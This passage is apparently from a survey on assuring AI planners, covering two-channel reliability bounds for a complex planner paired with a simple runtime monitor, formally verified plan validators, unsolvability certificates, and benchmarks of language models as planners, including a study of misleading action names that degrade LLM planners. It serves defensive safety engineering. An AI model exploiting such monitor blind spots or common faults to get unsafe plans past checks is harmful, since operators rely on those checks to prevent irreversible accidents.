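Littlewood and Strigini point out that people make mistakes in proofs, and so does the software that produces or checks them. When a proof turns out to be wrong, the true failure rate is still unknown and could be anywhere from very low to very high. The more fundamental problem, in their view, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and better proof techniques cannot ensure that the description matches the real world.

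The risk from a failure rate recurs on every run, but doubt about whether a component is perfect applies only once, because the component either contains a fault or does not. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) state in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a program never fails, over a period of any length, is therefore at least the probability that it is perfect.

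For a single run, a planner that fails on average once in 10,000 runs is a better choice than one with a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, because the second could be flawed and fail immediately. After about 100 runs, the first planner's chance of having failed has also reached 1 per cent. After 10,000 runs it is 63 per cent, while the second planner's is still at most 1 per cent. The argument for accepting a low failure rate therefore holds for a plan that someone will run once or a few times, but it weakens as the number of runs grows.

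Proof and testing also work better together. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation for an observer who is already 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults. After n hours without failure, that observer can expect about 10n more, whereas testing alone would give only even odds of another n. An operator can begin with a few copies of the system and extend the claim year by year as failure-free experience grows. Early users bear more risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

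The scheme needs that initial confidence, which they consider currently out of reach for machine-learning components because nobody understands well enough how those components work internally. They recommend surrounding the learned components with simpler ones that engineers can assure by conventional methods.

### Pairing a complex planner with a simple monitor

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much trust can be justified when a complex system is paired with a simpler one. The idea grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and much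 simpler.

In the chemical reactor, the complex channel is the planner and the simple one is a runtime monitor that keeps the catalyst valve shut while the tank is hot. Let p be the probability that, in a randomly chosen batch, the planner orders catalyst into a hot tank. Call the monitor perfect if it will never let such an order through, however long it operates, and let q be the probability that it is not perfect. A batch can then go in three ways:

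- The planner gets the order right, and there is no accident.
- The planner gets it wrong and the monitor is perfect, so the monitor blocks the order and there is no accident.
- The planner gets it wrong and the monitor is imperfect. The monitor might still block the order, but the calculation assumes the worst, that it does not.

Only the last case can produce an accident, so

P(accident) ≤ P(planner wrong and monitor imperfect)

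= P(planner wrong, given monitor imperfect) × P(monitor imperfect)

= p × q

The last line replaces "planner wrong, given monitor imperfect" with p. This is valid because a flaw in the monitor is a permanent fact about its design, and knowing about it doesn't change the chance that the planner will go wrong in today's batch. If the planner fails once in 1,000 batches and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per batch.

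Multiplying the overall failure rates of the planner and the monitor would underestimate how often both fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of batches are hard, that the planner and the monitor each fail on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each then fails on one batch in 1,000, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The actual rate is one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), because when one fails on a batch, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments with independently written programs that rule out assuming independence here.

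The bound understates the paired system's safety over many batches. A steady accident rate of one in 100,000 would give a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one accident in 10,000 batches. With the paired system, that chance is at most 1 per cent, because a perfect monitor prevents every such accident.

The calculation treats p and q as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and one discovery can raise both estimates. If the planner fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the chemistry, the people who specified the monitor may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always causes failure. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p × q, or roughly C + p × q.

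| Planner fails (p) | Monitor imperfect (q) | Common fault (C) | Bound per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Littlewood and Rushby offer the middle row as a plausible and conservative example. In the last row, the planner fails a tenth as often and the monitor is a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, yet the bound only halves, because the common fault dominates. To reach one in a million, the plant would have to reduce C itself, for example by giving the monitor its own thermometer and having different chemists set its limit.

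In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was issuing correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device watched for low fuel, but designers had set the warning computer to ignore it unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a common fault, a mistaken idea about how to judge whether a pump computer was healthy.

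The bound also requires a safe state. The reactor has one until the catalyst goes in, because operators can still cool or drain the hot material if the catalyst is blocked. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and for systems like this that must keep operating, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound on failures per hour, provided that something else can take over when the monitor raises an alarm.

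False alarms also matter. In the reactor, a false alarm delays a batch, but on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, one nearly had far worse consequences. The monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified. Even a perfect monitor therefore helps only if it checks the right property, which for the reactor means that someone has to set the temperature limit correctly.

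A monitor that only compares a thermometer reading with a limit is simple enough that a claim of perfection is believable. Other conditions are harder to monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a drone that must stay inside a fixed region, which conventional navigation equipment can check, with a self-driving car, whose monitor may need machine learning to recognise a pedestrian. A monitor that relies on machine learning brings back the uncertainty it was meant to remove.

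A small q still has to be justified. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 as credible, but concede that nobody had experience of assessing such a number. Clean tests help surprisingly little, because a monitor that fails very rarely would probably pass them too. In the worst case that Zhao and colleagues analysed, even an endless series of clean tests did not raise confidence in perfection. They propose a weaker claim, that the simple channel is "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate so low that it will probably never fail in its working life. A protection system that faces 100 demands in 50 years meets this standard if it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, which gives it at least a 99 per cent chance of no failures. By the rule of three, about 30,000 clean tests would support that rate. A claim of true perfection has to rest mainly on the monitor's design,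 and the best evidence for it is a formal specification of what the monitor must block and a machine-checked proof that its code meets that specification.

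## Proofs that a plan fits its model

A plan validator, like a simple runtime monitor, is small enough for a machine-checked proof. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. In a plant with 50 possible actions, a planner has to choose among about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 steps, while a validator goes through a single sequence once. Planners avoid trying most of the sequences, but every known method still takes exponential time on the hardest problems. Checking is slow only for very long plans, such as the billion or so moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs.

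### How a validator works

For a model like the batch reactor's, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Take the next action in the plan. If any of its preconditions fails in the current state, reject the plan.
3. Otherwise, change the facts listed in the action's effects, leave all other facts alone, and return to step 2.
4. When no actions remain, accept the plan if the goal holds, and reject it if not.

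| Plan | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | fill | yes | tank full |
| | cool | yes | tank full, contents cool |
| | add-catalyst | yes | tank full, contents cool, product ready |
| | drain | yes | product ready |
| Plan without cooling | fill | yes | tank full |
| | add-catalyst | no, contents not cool | (plan rejected) |

The validator accepts the first plan and rejects the second before reaching the drain step. A plan that stopped after add-catalyst would meet every precondition but not the goal, because the tank would still be full.

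### When rejecting a plan is safe

If a planner returns an invalid plan once in 1,000 batches, putting a correct validator between the planner and the executive means the executive gets no plan in that batch. A missing plan only causes a delay while the tank is empty, but it can be dangerous once the catalyst is in. Suppose the temperature is climbing and the planner returns a plan to quench the mixture with water, drain the tank and then run the cooling. The last step is invalid because cool requires a full tank, so the validator rejects the whole plan, including the quench that might have stopped the reaction.

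An operator can reduce this risk by requesting an emergency plan before the catalyst goes in, and allowing that irreversible step only once a validator has accepted the plan. But the emergency plan has to work from whatever state the tank is in when trouble starts, so the plant may need several plans.

### VAL and its successors

Most planning competitions use the standard validator, VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) points out that people trust a validator because it should be simpler than a planner and easier to inspect, but that VAL implements PDDL's complicated rules about time in C++, where mistakes are hard to spot.

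The rules are also ambiguous in places. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) describe an action that moves a car from the museum to the museum, where one effect removes the fact "car at museum" and another adds it. They found no rule in the PDDL specifications for which effect comes first, so some planners conclude that the car is at the museum and others that it is not. In a chemical plant, an action that pumped a tank's contents back into the same tank could leave it full under one reading and empty under the other. A plan based on the second reading might then fill a tank that was already full.

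Researchers removed such ambiguities by writing the rules in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A person supplies the main steps of a proof, and Isabelle fills in the details down to the axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can cause an error message but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich built a validator for classical planning this way in 2018. Classical planning, the kind used in the reactor example, has no durations or simultaneous actions. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle's language, wrote a validation program, and proved that the program follows the definition. Abdulaziz and Koller then did the same for temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. In their definition, removals come before additions, so the car is at the museum.

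Nobody can prove that such a definition captures what PDDL's designers intended. People have to judge that by reading it, so Abdulaziz and Koller kept their definition short and separate from the algorithm. They then proved that the algorithm accepts a plan if and only if the plan meets the definition.

### Durations and simultaneous actions

In temporal planning, an action has a start and an end, each with its own preconditions and effects. It also has an invariant, a condition that must hold between the two. Suppose cooling a reactor takes 30 minutes and the invariant is that the tank is full. A plan that drains the tank after ten minutes is invalid, even if the tank was full when cooling began.

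A temporal validator lists every moment at which an action starts or ends and applies the classical algorithm to these moments in chronological order. It also checks the invariants of every action in progress between consecutive moments.

Two events at the same moment must not interfere. They interfere if one changes a fact the other needs or adds a fact the other removes. For example, if cooling ends at minute 40 and makes "contents cool" true, add-catalyst must start strictly after minute 40 because it needs that fact.

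VAL requires users to set a minimum gap between such events, and it rejects otherwise valid plans if the setting is too large. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator calculates with exact fractions and accepts any gap above zero. They consider this an improvement, and it does simplify the definition. But no real valve can keep to a gap of a millionth of a second, so a plan with an irreversible step still needs a timing margin like the one Fox and colleagues measured.

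Abdulaziz and Koller tested their validator on plans that two temporal planners produced for problems from a 2014 competition. It reached the same verdict as VAL every time, so the test revealed no errors in VAL. It was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second. Its advantage is that it has been verified, which gives a reason to expect correct verdicts on plans that nobody has tested.

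### Certificates that no plan exists

If a planner reports that no plan exists, a validator has nothing to check. The organisers of a 2016 competition on unsolvable problems worried that planners would guess, so they disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported any of that domain's problems as unsolvable.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, had the planner produce evidence for its answer. Their certificate is a set of states that meets three conditions:

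- The initial state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- Every action that can run in a state in the set leads to a state in the set.

A plan would have to start inside the set and end outside it, but no action leads out, so there is no plan.

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump is broken, so the planner has only fill, add-catalyst and drain. A certificate is the set of all states in which the contents are not cool and the product is not ready. This set contains the initial state. It contains no goal state, because the goal requires the product to be ready. Fill and drain neither cool the contents nor make the product ready, and add-catalyst cannot run in any of these states because it requires cool contents. All three conditions hold, so the problem has no solution.

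The set contains only two states, one with the tank full and one with it empty. In a model with thirty facts, about 268 million states would meet the same two requirements. A checker can work with the formula that describes these states and test one action at a time, so it does not need to list them.

Every unsolvable problem has such a certificate, since the set of all reachable states always qualifies. However, some may have no short, easily checked certificate. If all of them had one, NP would equal PSPACE, which most theorists do not expect.

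Eriksson and colleagues adapted the Fast Downward planner to write certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable problems with two search heuristics. The planner had 30 minutes for each problem and the checker had four hours.

| Heuristic | Original planner proved unsolvable | Adapted planner wrote a certificate | Checker confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

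Requiring a confirmed certificate therefore cost between 30 and 42 per cent of the answers. Eriksson and colleagues had optimised neither program much.

A certificate checker can have bugs too. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (2026), a master's thesis, makes this point about a checker that Eriksson wrote in C++ for a later kind of certificate. The thesis project aimed to replace that checker with one written in Lean, another proof assistant, and the resulting *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* comes with a correctness proof.

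An operator does not need a certificate for a planner's "no plan" result if it only leads to waiting or asking an engineer. A certificate becomes valuable when someone will do something irreversible because of that result, such as dumping a batch or abandoning a stuck rover.

Engineers can also use certificates to support a safety claim, by specifying a hazard as the goal, such as "catalyst in a hot tank", and asking for proof that no plan reaches it. An accepted certificate shows that no sequence of actions in the model produces the hazard from the given initial state, whichever planner chooses the actions. A validator, in contrast, has to check each new plan.

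A related kind of certificate shows that no other plan has a lower cost. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), by Dold, Helmert and colleagues, introduced a format for these certificates. Traytel (2026) proved in Isabelle that the format is sound, in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*. Such a certificate matters for safety only if the costs in the model measure harm, such as a dose of radiation.

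### Unsolvable problems with time limits

Certifying that no plan exists is harder when actions have durations. In one example, someone has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a single match that burns for five seconds. Each fuse takes two seconds, and only one hand is free. Mending all three would take six seconds, so no plan exists. A person sees this at once, but a program that searches through possible timings may have to rule out a great many.

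*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) translates a planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. An existing model checker, which has no correctness proof, searches the network and writes a certificate that the goal is unreachable. A verified checker then tests the certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle that the network can reach its goal whenever the planning problem has a valid plan, so an unreachable goal means that no plan exists.

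The translation is inexact because it checks conditions on numerical quantities only at the start and end of an action, so the network may reach its goal when no real plan does. This can prevent the system from certifying that a problem is unsolvable, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

In a later revision of the paper, the system proved 75 of 397 unsolvable problems to be unsolvable. It ran out of time on 176, ran out of memory on 135 and gave no verdict on the other 11. Among tools without correctness proofs, nuXmv did best, with 146 proved, while UPPAAL proved 66. No tool proved more than three of the nine match-and-fuse problems.

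The certificates also assume that two runs of the same action never overlap. Without this assumption, whether a plan exists can be undecidable. The assumption is harmless for "cool the tank", because a tank cannot be cooled twice at once. But a modeller who uses one action for two interchangeable pumps could get a certificate that no plan exists, even though there is a plan that runs both pumps together.

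Wang and Abdulaziz report that Claude models wrote more than 99 per cent of the 15,800 lines that extend the proof to numerical quantities. Isabelle's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so AI authorship does not make the proof less reliable. People still have to read the definitions and the theorem, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### Planners proved correct

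Another approach is to prove the planner itself correct. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2021) does this for the method that turns a planning problem into a logical formula. The paper verifies the program that writes the formula and the program that turns a solution back into a plan. An existing solver, Kissat, searches for the solution.

For the reactor, the formula would include statements such as these:

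- If add-catalyst runs at step 3, the contents are cool just before step 3.
- If add-catalyst runs at step 3, the product is ready just after step 3.
- If the product becomes ready at step 3, add-catalyst ran at step 3.

If a programmer forgot statements of the last kind, the product could appear without any action, and the solver would return useless plans, which a validator would catch. If a programmer made the formula too strict, the solver would find no solution even though a plan existed, and a validator could not catch the mistake because it would have no plan to check.

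Abdulaziz and Kurz found an error of this second sort in Madagascar, a well-established planner, by comparing its results with those of their verified program. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar's formulas had no solution although the problem had a plan within the length limit. A verified planner can therefore be useful for testing faster ones, even if nobody runs it in a plant.

The proofs show that every plan the program returns is valid, and that the formula has a solution whenever a plan within the length limit exists.

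The proofs had drawbacks. The program that writes the formulas has about 1,200 lines, and its proof has about 17,500. The verified program was about ten times slower than Madagascar and often ran out of memory, because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it out. Across 26 test domains, Kissat solved about 12,100 of Madagascar's formulas but only about 8,000 of the verified program's. In the Transport domain, it solved 78 of Madagascar's formulas that had solutions but only 2 of the verified program's. But when the verified program did produce a formula, Kissat solved it considerably faster than Madagascar's.

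A guarantee that a planner will eventually find a correct plan doesn't limit how long the search takes, so the planner may still be too slow when, for example, a reactor is heating up.

### Plans that carry their own proof

A validator approves a plan, but another program has to carry it out. *Proof-carrying plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) proposed making the plan itself a program whose correctness a compiler can check. The work used Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant.

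In most programming languages, a function's type specifies only what kind of data it takes and returns, such as numbers or text. In Agda, the type can specify that the function turns any situation matching the initial state into one that meets the goal. The compiler accepts the function only with a proof that it does so. The reactor plan without cooling would have no such proof, so it would not compile.

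Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick wrote a program that generates these proofs automatically. Agda took between 10 and 42 seconds to check each of four plans of 9 to 24 actions. Most of that work was redundant. For the 24-action plan, 838 of the proof's nearly 900 steps only established that an action left some fact unchanged. After compilation, the plans they tried ran in 0.02 seconds.

*Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) adds conditions that a planner cannot check in advance, such as whether a taxi will have enough fuel. In the paper's example, every action uses one unit of fuel. A three-action plan finishes if the taxi starts with three units. If it starts with two, the program reports an error instead of beginning the third action. The paper leaves open what the controller should do next, which is the hard question if the second action was irreversible.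 It suggests running the plan in simulation first, which could reveal a predictable shortage.

The guarantee covers only the program's record of the world, which may not match the actual world. In the fuel example, the program subtracts one unit per action without reading a gauge, just as an executive might mark "cool" as done without checking the temperature. Hill and colleagues note that a realistic system might measure the fuel level instead.

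### What users still have to trust

Every proof relies on parts that nobody has proved correct, known as the trusted base. It includes the parser, which reads the PDDL file. If the parser skipped "(cool)" in the preconditions of add-catalyst, even a verified validator would accept the plan that leaves out cooling. Abdulaziz and Koller have not proved their parser correct, but they kept it short enough for people to check.

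Wang and Abdulaziz say that trusting their temporal certificates also means trusting the compiler, the hardware, Isabelle's kernel, the code generator that turns Isabelle definitions into a program, and the grounder, which replaces general templates with particular actions. If the grounder left out an action, the system could certify that no plan exists when the missing action would have made one possible.

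Every method here assumes that the planning model is correct. The planner and the validator usually work from the same model, so an error in it can affect both. This is the kind of common fault that Littlewood and Rushby add to their bound, and a better proof does not reduce it.

| Guarantee | What users still have to trust | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All those below | Planning model, parser, compiler, hardware | Anything missing from the model |
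| The plan is valid, according to VAL | VAL's code and its reading of PDDL | Plans that the planner failed to find |
| The plan is valid, according to a verified validator | The written definition of validity, Isabelle's kernel and code generator | Plans that the planner failed to find |
| No plan exists, in classical planning | The certificate checker, or the proof assistant that verified it | Unsolvable problems whose certificates are too large to produce or check |
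| No plan exists, in temporal planning | The grounder, Isabelle's kernel and code generator | Plans in which an action overlaps with itself |
| No cheaper plan exists | The certificate checker | Whether cost in the model measures harm |
| A verified SAT-based planner misses no plan within the length limit | The program that prepares its input, Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the solver | Longer plans, and limits on time and memory |
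| The compiled code follows a valid plan | Agda and its code extraction | Whether valves and sensors behave as the code records |

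## Benchmark tests of language models as planners

A language model that writes a plan as text has none of these guarantees. Nobody has proved anything about how it gets from a planning problem to a plan, so the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

### Language models against search planners

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with classical planners on 360 tasks, 45 from each of eight domains in a 2023 planning competition. They generated new tasks, so the language models had probably not seen them in training. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges towers of blocks.

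Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the domain file, the task file, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and VAL checked every plan. In a second round, random strings replaced all the names of actions, objects and relationships.

| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Original names | Random names |
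|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with the original names but fell just behind the classical planner, which is unaffected by renaming, when the names were random. Stronger language models have appeared since and would probably solve more problems.

Some of the language models' valid plans had more than 500 steps, and one wrong step would have made any of them invalid. If errors are independent, a system that gets a 500-step plan right half the time must get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

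PlanBench, a well-known benchmark from 2022, has a main test set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best conventional language model solved 62.6 per cent of them, and that no such model reached 5 per cent when the names in the problems were disguised. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent with ordinary names and 52.8 per cent with disguised ones. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, it solved 23.6 per cent.

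Sensitivity to names matters in practice because the labels in a real plant can look random, such as XV-2041 for a catalyst valve. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) found that deliberately misleading names hurt the performance of two reasoning models far more than random words did, although every task remained solvable.

### Domains with irreversible moves

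Three of the eight domains show different ways of getting stuck. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares in a grid. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, as *PACE* (2026) explains. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor and cannot cross painted tiles, so they can cut themselves off from tiles they still have to paint. In Spanner, an agent can only walk towards a gate, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. If it arrives with too few, it cannot go back for more.

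| Tasks solved, out of 45 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best classical planner | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 | 15 |
| Floortile | 25 | 21 | 10 |
| Spanner | 45 | 30 | 45 |

So language models do not generally fail when moves are irreversible. But the perfect scores in Spanner are less impressive than they look, because the simple rule of picking up all the spanners before moving on avoids every dead end. Many search planners have trouble there because they estimate the distance to the goal as if actions never made a fact false. Under that assumption, a single spanner could tighten every nut, so collecting a second one appears useless.

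Sokoban has no such rule. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, point out that every map is different and that moving one box can open or block a path for the others. Sokoban is therefore the better test of foresight, and the classical planner solved seven more tasks there than the language model did. The four-task gap in Floortile is weaker evidence, because a second attempt by the language model could easily close or widen it.

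Monti and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b on a much easier version of Sokoban, with one box in a straight corridor. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction, so the only difficulty is counting the squares. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. A small chance of miscounting at each square would explain this. However, the scoring was strict and counted one push too many as a failure, even though the box would already have been on its goal and against the wall.

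The Sokoban scores do not show whether a failed plan would have done lasting damage, which matters most when a step is irreversible. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 30 tasks. A failed plan might walk the agent through a wall, which is an illegal move, or push a box into a corner, which is legal but cannot be undone. Both count as unsolved, and Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind.

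### Why coverage is the wrong number

The scores so far measure coverage, the number of tasks a planner solves. A planner that returns no plan for a task scores the same as one that returns an invalid plan. In the reactor, having no plan delays a batch, while an invalid plan may put catalyst into a hot tank.

For the 115 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not solve, Corrêa and colleagues do not separate invalid plans from missing ones. The two extremes would look like this:

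| | Valid plans | No plan | Invalid plans | Share of offered plans that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classical planner, if free of bugs | 234 | 126 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, if it always gave up when stuck | 245 | 115 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, if it never gave up | 245 | 0 | 115 | 32% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage is 68 per cent in both cases. An operator without a validator could perhaps use the first version, but would be foolish to trust the second with an irreversible step.

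A benchmark of this size could not support a strong safety claim even if every plan were valid. By the rule of three, 360 valid plans out of 360 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 120. The 45 valid plans in Spanner are compatible with a rate of up to about one in 15. Both figures assume that the operator's problems resemble the benchmark's.

### How often failures are invalid plans

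Several other studies do separate the two kinds of failure, mostly with weaker language models. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 tasks in plain English and checked the answers against hidden PDDL models. They tested two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0 with six ways of prompting. None of these language models was trained to reason at length. Depending on the prompt, between 46 and 64 per cent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Such plans made up 89 per cent of all failures. Most of the rest ran to the end without reaching the goal.

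Of the 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, including some in which the language model acted step by step, only one ended with a claim that no plan existed.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found the same pattern when they renamed more and more of the relationships in Blocksworld, which made the problems harder to read but left them otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The language model never declined to answer, so all its other answers were invalid. A system that could recognise when it was likely to fail would have refused more often as more relationships were renamed.

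Newer language models do better but still produce invalid plans. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) tested agents that use software tools and gave each language model one chance to repair a rejected plan. The plan was still invalid in 23 per cent of turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 4 per cent with GPT-5 mini. The study's own search method ended with no plan, or hit its limit, in 11 per cent of turns. GPT-5 mini failed less often than search, but its failures produced invalid plans that someone could carry out, and its 4 per cent failure rate is far above one in a million.

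The same study found a weakness that a validator would miss. On tasks where the language models had produced no invalid plans, search's success rate was still 9.8 percentage points higher. In tasks where the order of steps mattered, much of the gap came from valid plans with extra or misplaced steps that changed the state. If an extra step sends a payment, for example, a valid plan could make the same payment twice.

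*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems of increasing size. In the main tests, the model began to fail on some problems as they grew, but its correct plans stayed as short as possible, so an operator would not have seen plans become needlessly long before some became invalid. Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while search planners limited to 60 seconds could not get past about 25. Failed answers tended to follow unusually long reasoning, which might serve as a warning, but nobody has shown that it would catch enough failures.

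### When no plan exists

Sometimes the right answer is that there is no plan, as when the reactor's cooling pump is broken.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 per cent as impossible and returned an empty plan for 19 per cent. For the other 54 per cent it wrote a full plan, which was bound to be wrong. When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, it recognised only 16 per cent of the impossible problems and also declared 11.5 per cent of solvable problems impossible.

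The language models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested did worse, recognising unsolvable tasks in 32 of 360 attempts. In 22 of those successes the model answered all at once, and 13 of the 22 came from a single task in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. Both results concern older language models, so current ones may be better at recognising unsolvable tasks. A high coverage score would not show whether they are, because a planner gets no credit for stopping when every task in the benchmark is solvable.

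### Acting one step at a time

A language model can also act as an agent, choosing one action, seeing what happens and then choosing the next. This ought to help, since the agent can check the state before doing anything irreversible. It could also write a complete plan first and then carry it out, so it should do at least as well as a model that answers all at once.

In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best result fell from 77.5 per cent of solvable tasks to 40 per cent. The agents could check the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. An action whose precondition was not met ended the attempt, as it might in a real plant, and about two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended this way.

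Failed preconditions still ended 66 per cent of attempts when a second call to the same language model acted as a critic and reviewed each action beforehand, compared with 67 per cent without the critic. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state itself, so it was likely to repeat the agent's errors about the state. In the terms of Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the planner and its monitor had a large common fault.

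Restricting a language model to valid moves does not ensure that it chooses good ones. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), language models tried to solve sliding-tile puzzles by choosing only from a list of valid moves. None solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking got stuck in a loop in every trial.

### What the tests left out

Corrêa and colleagues tested only classical planning, with one agent, predictable actions and a fully known state. They accepted any valid plan, however long, so their results provide little evidence of whether the models can find the cheapest plan or the one with the lowest dose of radiation. Bohnet and colleagues measured plan length, but only in one domain, where a formula gives the answer.

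The comparison also left out durations and numerical quantities, and a model of a real reactor needs both. One of the domains that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote had numerical limits on server load, and it was not consistently harder than the others. This is limited evidence from old language models, and it involves counting rather than continuous change.

All these benchmarks also assume the planning model is correct, so they would not penalize a plan that exploited the missing "(cool)" in the reactor's domain file. A language model might have an advantage over a search planner, which uses only the file, because its training text covers chemistry and it could infer that combining catalyst with hot material may be unsafe. But scoring based on that file would give no extra credit to an answer that accounted for this danger, and replacing the names with random strings would remove the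 clue.

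## Experiments with neuro-symbolic planners

The benchmark studies used VAL only to grade the language models' answers. A neuro-symbolic design puts a symbolic component inside the planning system, either to stop bad plans before they reach the machine or to prevent the system from producing them. Researchers have tried four main designs, which differ in what the symbolic component guarantees.

### Generate and check

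Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, described a loop with four steps:

1. A language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. "Hard" critics test correctness, as VAL does. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves.
3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
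4. Otherwise the system turns the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, and 70 per cent of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10 per cent of Blocksworld problems with disguised names. The system returned only plans that VAL had accepted, so whenever it failed, it returned no plan. Like any language model paired with a correct validator, the loop is sound but incomplete.

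The title is out of date now that Gemini 3.1 Pro outscores search planners on some tests, but the case for an outside critic does not depend on the title's claim. In one of the group's experiments, GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Newer models are much better judges. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, found that GPT-5 judged plans from PlanBench correctly 99.59 per cent of the time. Even so, about one in 290 of the plans it accepted was invalid, whereas a correct validator accepts no invalid plans.

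### Soteria's checks before and during execution

The plans in those tests were fixed lists of actions, but many real tasks need plans with branches. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a generate-and-check system for such plans. The system controls agents that call software tools, for example to cancel an airline booking. Many of these calls are hard to undo.

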